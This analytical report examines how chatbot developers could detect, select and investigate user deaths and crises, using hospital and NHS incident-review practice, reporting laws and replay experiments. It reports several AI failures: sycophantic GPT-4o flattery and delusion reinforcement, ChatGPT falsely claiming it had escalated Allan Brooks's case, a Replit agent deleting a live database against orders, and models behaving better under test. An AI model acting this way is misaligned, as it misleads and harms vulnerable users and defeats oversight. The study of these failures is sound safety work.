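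A full review would also look beyond the company. In September, OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI argued this to move the cases, but a reviewer would want to examine the same areas for contributing factors. OpenAI can change only its own part and would need the province's help to understand the rest.

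### A fault that OpenAI explained in detail

OpenAI has shown that it can publish a frank analysis of a failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's short first explanation "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

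The longer account first explains what caused the fault. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

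OpenAI also explained why it did not stop the release. The new version had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers had been studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

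This is close to a root cause analysis, because it identifies several contributing factors, traces a bad decision to missing information and explains why that information was missing. OpenAI also promised changes, including a strong commitment to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good.

The account would still fall short of what the Joint Commission expects of a hospital, because OpenAI gave no job titles, few firm dates and no measure of success for its changes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months later that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify the fixes. The brief's questions included who had approved the release and whether OpenAI had told users that they might have received harmful replies.

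OpenAI's accounts of individual deaths contain much less. In the Tumbler Ridge letter, OpenAI admits that it missed the second account and would now decide differently about the first. But it doesn't explain how staff weighed the evidence in June 2025, or why the detection system failed. OpenAI has published a legal defence and general statements about safeguards in response to Raine's death.

Some of this difference is reasonable. The sycophancy fault had no named victim whose privacy was at stake, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, and no family was suing over it. A death is harder to explain than a change in a model's tone. Even so, a company could describe, without quoting any private conversation, which safeguards operated, which tests it lacked and what it changed.

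The sycophancy account may also bear on Raine's case. He died two weeks before the faulty update, so the update cannot have contributed. But if OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy in late April, it presumably released the version of ChatGPT that Raine used without one too. OpenAI has not published an analysis of this possible connection, which a review of his death would have had good reason to examine.

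### Whether the law requires a report

Suppose a woman dies by suicide after confiding in a general-purpose chatbot for months, and her family sends the transcript to the chatbot's developer. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report some incidents, but few of these laws would cover her death.

| Law | Must the developer report her death? | To whom and by when | Must it analyse causes? | Status in December 2026 |
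|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only if the chatbot counts as "high-risk" and may have led to the death | National authority, within 10 days | Yes | Due to apply from August 2026, but see below |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Arguably, if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models | EU AI Office, "without undue delay" | Yes, under a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |
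| California SB 243 | No, only yearly totals | State Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | Not applicable | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York companion law | No | Not applicable | No | In force since November 2025 |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report a single death. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a person's death. Article 73 requires the provider to report a death within ten days, investigate it, and consider corrective action. But the article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure, and general-purpose chatbots are not normally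 classed as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027, which would leave Article 73 with little to apply to until then.

Article 55 is more relevant to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies. Under a voluntary code of practice, which all three have signed, developers should also report deaths within ten days and provide a root cause analysis. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers using the Commission's reporting template at first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in a final report.

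Both articles apply only if there is a link between the system and the death, so a developer that doubts the link might decide that it has nothing to report. The Joint Commission's seven-day rule avoids this circularity.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that a general-purpose product might qualify. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If the chatbot had given the woman a hotline number three times, those referrals might add three to the total, but the state would not learn from the report that she had died. New York's law on AI companions also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but does not require operators to report a death.

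California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophes. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), injury or death after developers lose control of a model, and a model's deception of its own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. A chatbot's bad reply to a suicidal user fits none of these. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act uses the same definition but requires a report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

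A catastrophe under SB 53 involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below that number. A fault that contributed to one death a week for two years would be involved in about 100 deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues raise as an open problem how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

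They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. Automated monitoring alone can't make up for that. In one study they cite, of technical faults in AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Monitors seem even less likely to detect what happens to a user after she closes the app.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants the law to require reports of violent threats. A similar duty to report deaths would be difficult in practice, because a developer will know very little in the first few days. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose reporting in stages. The first report would identify the system, the harm and any suspected causes, and mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. The developer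 would add its analysis in later reports under the same case number.

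## Finding incidents and choosing which to review

A chatbot's developer may learn of a user's death from a newspaper six months later, or may never learn of it. Developers can find out about cases through several channels, each of which misses different people.

### How a developer hears of a case

| Channel | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flags | Open talk of suicide, violence or another listed topic | Hints, harms nobody listed, and anything that happens after the chat |
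| Human reviewers | Context that software misreads | Conversations that no flag or sample brings to them |
| Users | Harm that the user recognises | People who have died, and people who still believe the delusion |
| Families | Deaths, and facts about the person's life | People whose relatives can't open the account or don't know about it |
| Doctors | Illness, along with a medical history | People who never seek care or don't mention the chatbot |
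| Coroners and police | Deaths that officials investigate | Survivors, and deaths where nobody examines the phone |
| Press | Cases that someone wants to make public | Private or undramatic cases |
| Lawsuits | Cases with a saved log and a willing lawyer | Families who can't sue or don't want to |

Automatic flags depend on someone deciding to look for a particular harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They found that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, though by November it was looking for talk of suicide and self-harm. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems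 flagged hundreds of his messages in those same early months. Both accounts could be true, because software can score messages for self-harm even if nobody is assigned to read the scores.

Newer tools search more widely. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations and explain what went wrong, including some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. Such a tool might detect a chatbot affirming a user's delusion, which a search for self-harm would miss. But it would still have only the conversation, which could not show whether the user came to harm.

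People judge context better than software does, but developers employ few of them for this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that other staff or contractors read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Someone grading answers for quality may come across a person in danger, so developers should give graders a quick way to refer the case.

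A flag can also fail to reach the person who needs it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such a failure in October. Days earlier, the child safety group Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Outside tests can expose a fault before it hurts anyone, but they can't identify users who have already been harmed.

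Some of the first evidence of delusional crises that OpenAI received was praise from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. A developer that counts only complaints would miss these users, because people this pleased with a product don't complain about it.

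Families often learn late about a relative's conversations with a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg had told ChatGPT to keep everything private, and her mother searched her text messages, search history and journals before finding the chats, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* (2025). Rottenberg had been dead for six months when her mother's essay first made the connection to ChatGPT public on 18 August 2025, the date the AI Incident Database gives for the incident.

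Official records have different gaps. Alex Taylor, 35, had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder and reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he charged at them with a knife. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Taylor had told ChatGPT he meant to provoke police into shooting him. A search of suicide records could easily miss a death like his. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths can send a company a formal report, which the company must answer within 56 days. But the coroner first has to know that the chatbot was involved.

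Reporters have filled some of these gaps. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. A better system would find cases without depending on journalists. Morrin (2026) proposes that clinics collect cases as they arise. Patients would consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the transcripts to the patients' later health.

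### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. He gave up the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT. As Nolan recounts, after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, it wrote that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review, and later that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". Both statements were false, because ChatGPT had no way to start a human review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but the claims were so insistent that he contacted the company to check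 whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

The false claims could have hidden the case, because a user who believes he has already reported a problem has less reason to report it again. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing his psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. Adler found their replies, which included advice on personalisation settings, largely generic or misdirected. Nobody passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

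OpenAI might also have found Brooks without his help by using classifiers it had developed with researchers at MIT to detect flattery and similar behaviour, and had made public. When Adler ran them on the transcript, they rated more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that Brooks was unique, according to Futurism. We can't tell from these figures how many ordinary conversations would score as high, so OpenAI would have needed to test the classifiers on healthy users' conversations before relying on them to flag conversations. Its spokesperson said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

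Three inexpensive changes would address what went wrong. The developer could test that its chatbot never claims to have made a report. It could add a button that files a report and gives the user a case number. Trained staff could answer messages that describe psychological harm, as Adler recommended.

### Why recent use is not enough

Suppose a developer decided to review the death of every person who had used its chatbot in the previous week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the more than 900 million it gave that February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's risk, the expected number of suicides among its users would be:

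1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year, or about 300 a day.

The result is only a rough guide, because it depends on several assumptions.

- Age. The calculation gives users the same average risk as the whole world population. That population includes young children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely have accounts, so the true figure could be higher. Older people have high suicide rates in many countries and probably use chatbots less, which would lower it.
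- Country. Rates vary widely. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, the total would be 168,000 a year. At half the world rate, it would be 54,000, which is still about 150 a day.
- Overlap. The calculation treats weekly users as a fixed group who keep using ChatGPT until they die. In reality people come and go, some have more than one account, and some stop writing weeks before their death.
- Distress. People with mental health problems may be more likely than others to use a chatbot. NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

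No plausible correction would reduce 108,000 to a number that a company could investigate in full. It is nearly 70 times the 1,575 reports of sentinel events of every kind that the Joint Commission received in 2024. Recent use is also weak evidence of cause when a seventh of the world's population uses the product each week. So recent use alone cannot trigger a full review.

The same arithmetic does not show that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, about 1,080 more of them would die each year, and nobody could detect the increase from the total number of suicides alone. Finding an effect of that size would require death records and a comparison group.

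### Talk of suicide as a trigger

A developer could instead look for users who talk about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds among 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million people a week.

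A conversation about suicide calls for a careful reply, but it is a poor predictor of death within the week. At the world rate, about 2,100 users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs that week, they would make up only about one in 870 of the users who did. The real proportion must be lower, since some people never mention their plans to a chatbot.

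Finding the 1.8 million people is difficult. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially as its methods improve, and that a detector for something so rare will produce false alarms. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of the people who show explicit signs and wrongly flag only 1 percent of everyone else. Each week it would correctly flag 1.62 million people and wrongly flag about 12 million, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger.

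Reviewers may also disagree about which replies were bad. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. A developer should have two people read each selected conversation independently and record where they disagree.

### How England moved to planned selection

England's National Health Service (NHS) has changed how it chooses which incidents to investigate. Under its 2015 Serious Incident Framework, an NHS organisation had to investigate every event that met the definition of a serious incident, normally by root cause analysis and within 60 working days. Staff could spend much of their time writing reports on similar falls. In August 2022, NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and asked organisations to switch by autumn 2023.

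The new framework has no general severity threshold that automatically starts an investigation. Each organisation studies its own incident reports, complaints and other records to identify its main risks, then writes a plan for responding to each. It may choose a full investigation when it doesn't yet understand a risk. For a familiar problem, it can have the staff involved discuss it briefly, or examine many similar events together. If it already knows the causes, it can spend the time on the remedy.

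Some events still require a full investigation regardless of the plan, including "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. The rule on deaths is circular because it requires a judgment about the cause before the investigation that is meant to establish it. The Joint Commission's seven-day window avoids this problem.

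NHS England tried the approach with a group of early adopters before introducing it nationally. Early evaluations dealt mainly with how organisations implemented the framework, so they can't show whether harm to patients fell. Comparing incident counts from before and after wouldn't show this either, because the NHS replaced its national system for recording incidents during the same period.

The case for copying the framework therefore rests on its reasoning. A team with time for 20 good investigations will probably learn more by choosing 20 cases than by rushing through 200. But whoever chooses the cases can avoid embarrassing ones. NHS organisations have to agree their plans with the local bodies that oversee them, and a chatbot developer has no such overseer. It could partly make up for this by publishing its selection rules before applying them and letting an outsider check the cases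 it turned down.

### Four selection rules

A developer could combine four rules, each of which finds cases that the others miss.

| Rule | What the developer must know | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every known death with a relevant conversation in a fixed window | That the person died, and which account was theirs | Nobody has to judge the cause first | Deaths the developer never hears about |
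| Every case where a safeguard flagged danger and no one acted | What should have followed each flag | Finds faults before anyone dies | Danger that no safeguard detected |
| A random sample of flagged conversations | Nothing about outcomes | Shows how the system usually behaves | Rare disasters, and unflagged conversations |
| Near misses and cases that ended well | That someone came through a crisis | The person can explain what helped | People who don't come forward |

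For deaths, there is no discharge date to count from, so the developer has to count back from the death to the last relevant conversation. A thirty-day window would be a reasonable start. The developer also needs to define "relevant" in writing, covering at least suicide, violence, apparent delusions and changes to medical treatment. It should log deaths that fall just outside the window so it can learn whether thirty days is too short.

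Developers can manage this rule today only because they hear of so few deaths. If one in ten of the 108,000 had discussed suicide with ChatGPT in their last month, a company with complete death records would face 10,800 cases a year. It would need to review each briefly and choose some for a full review.

"Ignored flag" also needs a precise definition. If a flag counted as ignored whenever no person had read the conversation, nearly all of the 1.8 million people a week would qualify. It would be better to count a flag as ignored when the developer didn't take a step its own rules required, such as alerting a parent or referring the case to a senior reviewer. Software can count every missed step, and reviewers can then examine the patterns and the gravest cases. The Tumbler Ridge account would have counted only if OpenAI's rules had required a referral, so reviewers should also examine cases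 where staff disagreed about what to do.

Random sampling protects against hindsight bias, because the reviewers read each conversation without knowing how it ended. It also lets them estimate how often poor replies occur. If 100 of 1,000 sampled flagged conversations contain a poor reply, the true share among all flagged conversations is probably between 8 and 12 percent. The sample should also include some unflagged conversations, because reviewers cannot otherwise estimate what the detector misses.

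The developer should sample users and then read across each user's conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the study JCOTS reviewed, examined 19 harmed users who had 4,761 conversations. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the average was about 82, so a few very long ones held much of the material. A reviewer who drew one conversation at random would usually get a short one and could miss the pattern of harm.

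Near misses are the easiest to neglect. Brooks survived and recovered, so a review limited to deaths would miss his case, which exposed a false claim by the chatbot, a failure in customer support and unused classifiers. Cases that ended well are also useful for comparison. If ChatGPT recommended a crisis line both to users who died and to users who got help, reviewers can ask what else differed. But the people who come forward may have been less ill or had more support.

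A developer that can do 40 full reviews a year might reserve half for deaths and ignored flags, and half for near misses and cases that stand out in the random sample. Setting these numbers in advance would keep the developer from using all 40 reviews on cases that drew bad publicity in a single month.

### What happens if only lawsuits lead to reviews

Without such rules, a developer will tend to examine the cases that lead to lawsuits, which are a poor sample of the deaths. Suppose 1,000 people died after relevant conversations, and the chatbot gave a clearly dangerous reply in 100 of those cases. If families find the log one time in five, they will read 20 logs with a dangerous reply and 180 without one. If they sue over ten of the 20 and three of the 180, 77 percent of the lawsuits will involve a dangerous reply, compared with 10 percent of the deaths.

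A reviewer who read only those 13 logs would greatly overestimate how often the chatbot gives shocking replies. She might also miss a more common fault, where the chatbot fails for weeks to pick up on a user's hints. Families are less likely to sue over this because there is no single sentence to quote in a complaint. And because all 13 people died, she couldn't tell whether the same replies also appear in the chats of users who came to no harm.

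A legal complaint also presents only selected evidence. OpenAI argues that the Raine family's original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam Raine's chats that needed more context. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but reviewers should read the whole log in any case. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI developers are selective too, and are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

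Rottenberg's parents did not sue, so a developer that reviewed only litigated deaths would not have reviewed hers. In October 2026 her mother, Laura Reiley, urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Such access would raise hard questions about the privacy of people who can no longer consent. But if the researchers could choose the cases themselves, which deaths they studied would not depend on whether a family sued or a company wanted to look good.

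## Reconstructing what happened between the user and the system

After a developer chooses a case, its reviewers need to establish what the user wrote, how the system responded and why. A saved transcript is only part of the evidence. Sophie Rottenberg's transcript shows that ChatGPT gave her a crisis line number, but it doesn't show whether any software had scored her messages as dangerous or what OpenAI had decided to do about such scores.

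### The records a reviewer needs

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full conversations across all sessions, with times | How the exchange developed, and how long and how late the user wrote |
| Model and system version, with settings | Which software produced each reply |
| System instructions | What the developer had told the model to do before the user wrote anything |
| Stored memory and personal settings | What the system carried over from earlier conversations |
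| Classifier scores and thresholds | What the software detected, and how close it came to triggering a safeguard |
| Routing records | Whether the system passed a message to another model, such as one meant for crises |
| Human reviewers' decisions | Who read the conversation, what they could see and why they did or didn't act |
| Change logs | What the developer had altered shortly before the replies changed |
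| Launch decisions | Who set the thresholds, and which risks they accepted |

A relative who can unlock the user's phone may find the conversations and perhaps the stored memory. Only the developer has the rest.

Reviewers need every session because some patterns develop over months. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raine family's lawyers, notes that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and only later confided in it. According to the family's court filings, the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. Reviewers would need the full history to check that figure and to find out how many of the chatbot's mentions were referrals to a crisis line.

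The cases of the 19 harmed users whose messages JCOTS cited also show why reviewers need the earlier conversations. In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, the researchers who analysed those logs report that most of the users who became delusional believed their chatbot was sentient and formed a strong bond with it. A reviewer who read only the last conversation would find the belief already in place and couldn't see which replies had encouraged it.

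Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, connect records like these to possible causes. They wrote for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but much of their framework also fits chatbots. It has three classes of factor:

- System factors are the same for every user. They include training data, the ratings used in training, the system instructions and the software around the model.
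- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with false information. For a chatbot, a stored memory could be one.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. A chatbot might fail to connect a hopeless remark with one the user made a week earlier. The term describes flaws in a system's output and doesn't imply that it has a humanlike mind.

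Change logs help identify only system factors, and users' messages only contextual ones, while the model's replies and written reasoning help identify all three kinds of factor. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

The framework is a source of hypotheses, and its example is a security flaw in an office assistant. The framework has no category for the user's own circumstances, so anyone reviewing a death has to add one.

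### Keeping the records long enough

Records can disappear before anyone asks for them. OpenAI erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If Rottenberg had deleted her conversations the week before she died, they would normally have been gone before her parents knew they existed. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or memory, so a relative looking through the account would not see them.

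The gap can be wider when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally removes those inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it has agreed with some business customers to retain nothing. Reviewers would then depend on whatever the other company had saved.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a set period, and longer if someone needs to investigate. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, even if nobody has reported one. For chatbots, that would include conversations about suicide. But developers would then keep people's most painful disclosures the longest, and users who knew this might disclose less.

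A developer could reduce that cost by locking flagged conversations until someone reports an incident. If a user deletes a chat, the developer could erase the words but keep a short record of the date, the model version, the classifier scores and any safeguard that operated. That record would still reveal that the person had been in distress, so the developer should limit who can see it and eventually erase it too. If someone reports a death, the developer should immediately stop all deletion on the account.

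Some conversations that users deleted in 2025 may still exist because a court in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. An order of 9 October ended this duty for most new chats but left those already saved accessible (Willison, 2025).

The developer also has to preserve the system itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for every model version, covering changes to training data, feedback and the surrounding software. Rerunning an old conversation also requires a working copy of the model. If a death involved GPT-4o, OpenAI could rerun the user's conversations only if it had kept the model after withdrawing it from ChatGPT.

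### What the logs leave out

Even a complete log covers only what the user typed and what the system did. It doesn't show whether the user was drinking, whether a doctor had changed her medication, or whether she also used another chatbot. It also can't establish intent, because a person may write about death for months without planning to die, and another may conceal a plan.

Stein-Erik Soelberg posted YouTube videos of himself scrolling through hours of his conversations with ChatGPT, which told him he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed that people were conspiring against him. But *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) found no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother in the public chats. He may have had such a conversation and not filmed it, or he may never have told ChatGPT what he intended. The full log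 could rule out an unfilmed conversation, but his state of mind would still be uncertain.

People close to a user often know things that aren't in the log. A woman suing OpenAI under the pseudonym Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who then stalked her. In *Declaration of Jane Doe*, Doe (2026) states that he became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea with ChatGPT. He sent her many of the chats, and in July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on it and seek help. She has an interest in the lawsuit's outcome, so a reviewer would compare her account with messages from that time. But the reviewer couldn't learn from the chat log alone how he behaved when she confronted him.

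### Interviewing the people who knew the user

Suicide researchers gather this kind of evidence through a method called the psychological autopsy. An interviewer talks to relatives, friends and clinicians about the person's last months, then combines their accounts with medical and other records. Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues in Los Angeles developed the method in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Researchers later used it to study what people who die by suicide have in common.

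Its weaknesses are well known. Relatives may not have known what the person was thinking, or may leave out facts they are ashamed of. They know the outcome, and the interviewer usually does too, so hindsight bias can make ordinary remarks seem like warnings. Grief and anger can affect whom relatives blame, and their memories fade or change as they talk to each other and read the news. Critics such as the psychologist Heidi Hjelmeland doubt that anyone can reliably diagnose a mental illness in a dead person from interviews with others.

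In a death involving a chatbot, the developer has a dated record in the person's own words, which earlier researchers mostly lacked. Interviewers can ask a sister what she noticed in the second week of March before she reads what her brother wrote that week. If she describes a sudden change and the log shows one on the same dates, the two accounts support each other. Her memory would be much weaker evidence if she had already read the log.

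The developer could involve families as follows.

1. An outside clinician with experience of bereavement makes the first contact, explains who will see the answers and makes clear that relatives may refuse. A company lawyer should not make this call, and relatives may want advice from their own.
2. The clinician interviews several people separately with the same basic questions, including what else had happened in the person's life and who else was helping.
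3. Relatives choose whether to read any of the log. Some will want every word, while others may want a summary or nothing at all.
4. They correct the draft timeline, add questions of their own and receive the findings.

Interviewing the family soon after the funeral may be cruel, but after a year they will remember the details less reliably. The clinician can let them choose when to talk, while the developer secures its records immediately. Legal privilege determines whether a court could demand the interview notes.

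Reviewers should mark each entry in their timeline as logged, reported by a named person, or inferred. They should also interview people who came through similar crises, for comparison.

### Replay as a test of cause

A log may show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply just after the developer changed the model. This doesn't prove that the change caused the reply, because the conversation had also grown longer and the user had become more distressed. Reviewers can test whether the change was responsible by replaying the conversation.

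1. They choose a turn and load everything the system had at that moment: the earlier messages, instructions, memory and model version.
2. They generate the next reply many times without changing anything.
3. They change one element, such as a stored memory, and generate the same number of replies.
4. Raters who don't know which version produced each reply judge whether it is unsafe, using a definition written in advance.
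5. The reviewers compare the two rates.

Repetition matters because a model's replies are partly random. Suppose 60 of 200 replies (30 percent) are unsafe with the memory in place and 24 of 200 (12 percent) are unsafe without it. The true difference is likely between about 10 and 26 percentage points, so the memory made an unsafe reply more likely at that turn, although some replies were unsafe without it. A single rerun with the memory would have been safe 70 percent of the time, and a safe result might have led the reviewers to dismiss a real fault.

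The replay should include the whole conversation up to the chosen turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that the share of safe replies from three downloadable models fell as a simulated, persistently adversarial user continued the conversation.

Replaying a conversation is most reliable for one reply at a time, because once the chatbot's answer changes, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense. Reviewers could have another AI system play the user, but the Center for Humane Technology points out that nobody has established how accurately AI systems simulate people. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

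No number of replays can show what the person would have done after reading a better reply. She might have called her sister, closed the app or found another chatbot. Replays can support the claim that a fault made a dangerous reply more likely, but whether that reply contributed to her death remains a matter of judgment.

### What ROGUE-AI adds

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to publicly reported failures of AI agents, such as deleted files and unwanted payments. None of these incidents involved a user in a mental health crisis, but the test's design is useful. The paper's system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds the reported situation offline, along with a matched control that differs only in lacking the hazard blamed in the report.

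In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had forbidden changes. The report blamed the fact that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt incident, the software's tests used the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The quantity that Wang and colleagues estimate for each model is:

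effect of the hazard = probability of harm with the hazard − probability of harm without it.

The experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, so the difference between incident and control sessions measures the hazard's effect in the rebuilt situation. Across all incidents, ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of 108 attempts. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions, compared with at most 1 percent of control sessions.

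The researchers also tested edits that might prevent the harm. Changing one thing at the first harmful step removed the harm in 118 of 208 harmful sessions. Separately, they added a warning that named the hazard, and harm fell for all five models, to 2 percent for one of them. When they instead added a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83 and 98 percent, so the extra text alone did not produce the improvement.

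Reviewers of chatbot incidents can copy the matched control, the repeated runs and the placebo note, and they should also copy the fact checks. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 incident records using more detailed sources, and another two conflicted with their sources. Lawsuits and news reports about a death may contain similar errors. A developer can replay the actual conversation, whereas ROGUE-AI had to reconstruct each incident from public accounts and fill gaps with neutral defaults.

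Harm is much harder to measure in a conversation. Software can check whether a database still exists, but people have to decide whether a reply to a suicidal user was unsafe, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about this. One of ROGUE-AI's conditions is that no behaviour by the model can cause the harm once the hazard is gone. Suicide can't meet that condition, since a person may die whatever the chatbot writes. Reviewers therefore have to measure unsafe replies instead of deaths.

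ROGUE-AI also tests current models. A developer investigating a death would need to run the version the user had to explain what happened, and then the current version to find out whether other users still face the same fault.

### A worked case

The following fictional case combines features of several kinds of incident. Ruth, 38, is a school administrator who has recently separated from her husband. She uses a general-purpose chatbot most evenings for about a month and dies by suicide on 4 April. Her sister finds the conversations and writes to the developer in June.

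| Date | What happened | Question at this decision point | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ruth asks for help sleeping and says she is tired of people suggesting therapy. The system stores "Do not suggest therapy" in its memory. | Why did a passing remark become a lasting instruction? | The memory entry, the message behind it and the rules for what the system may store |
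| 14 March | She writes that her children would manage better without her. A classifier scores the message 0.68. The threshold for showing crisis resources is 0.70. | Why was the threshold 0.70? | The score, and the launch record showing how many missed cases and false alarms staff accepted |
| 21 March | The developer updates the model, and its replies to Ruth become more agreeable. | Did the update cause the change? | The change log, and replays of the same turns on both versions |
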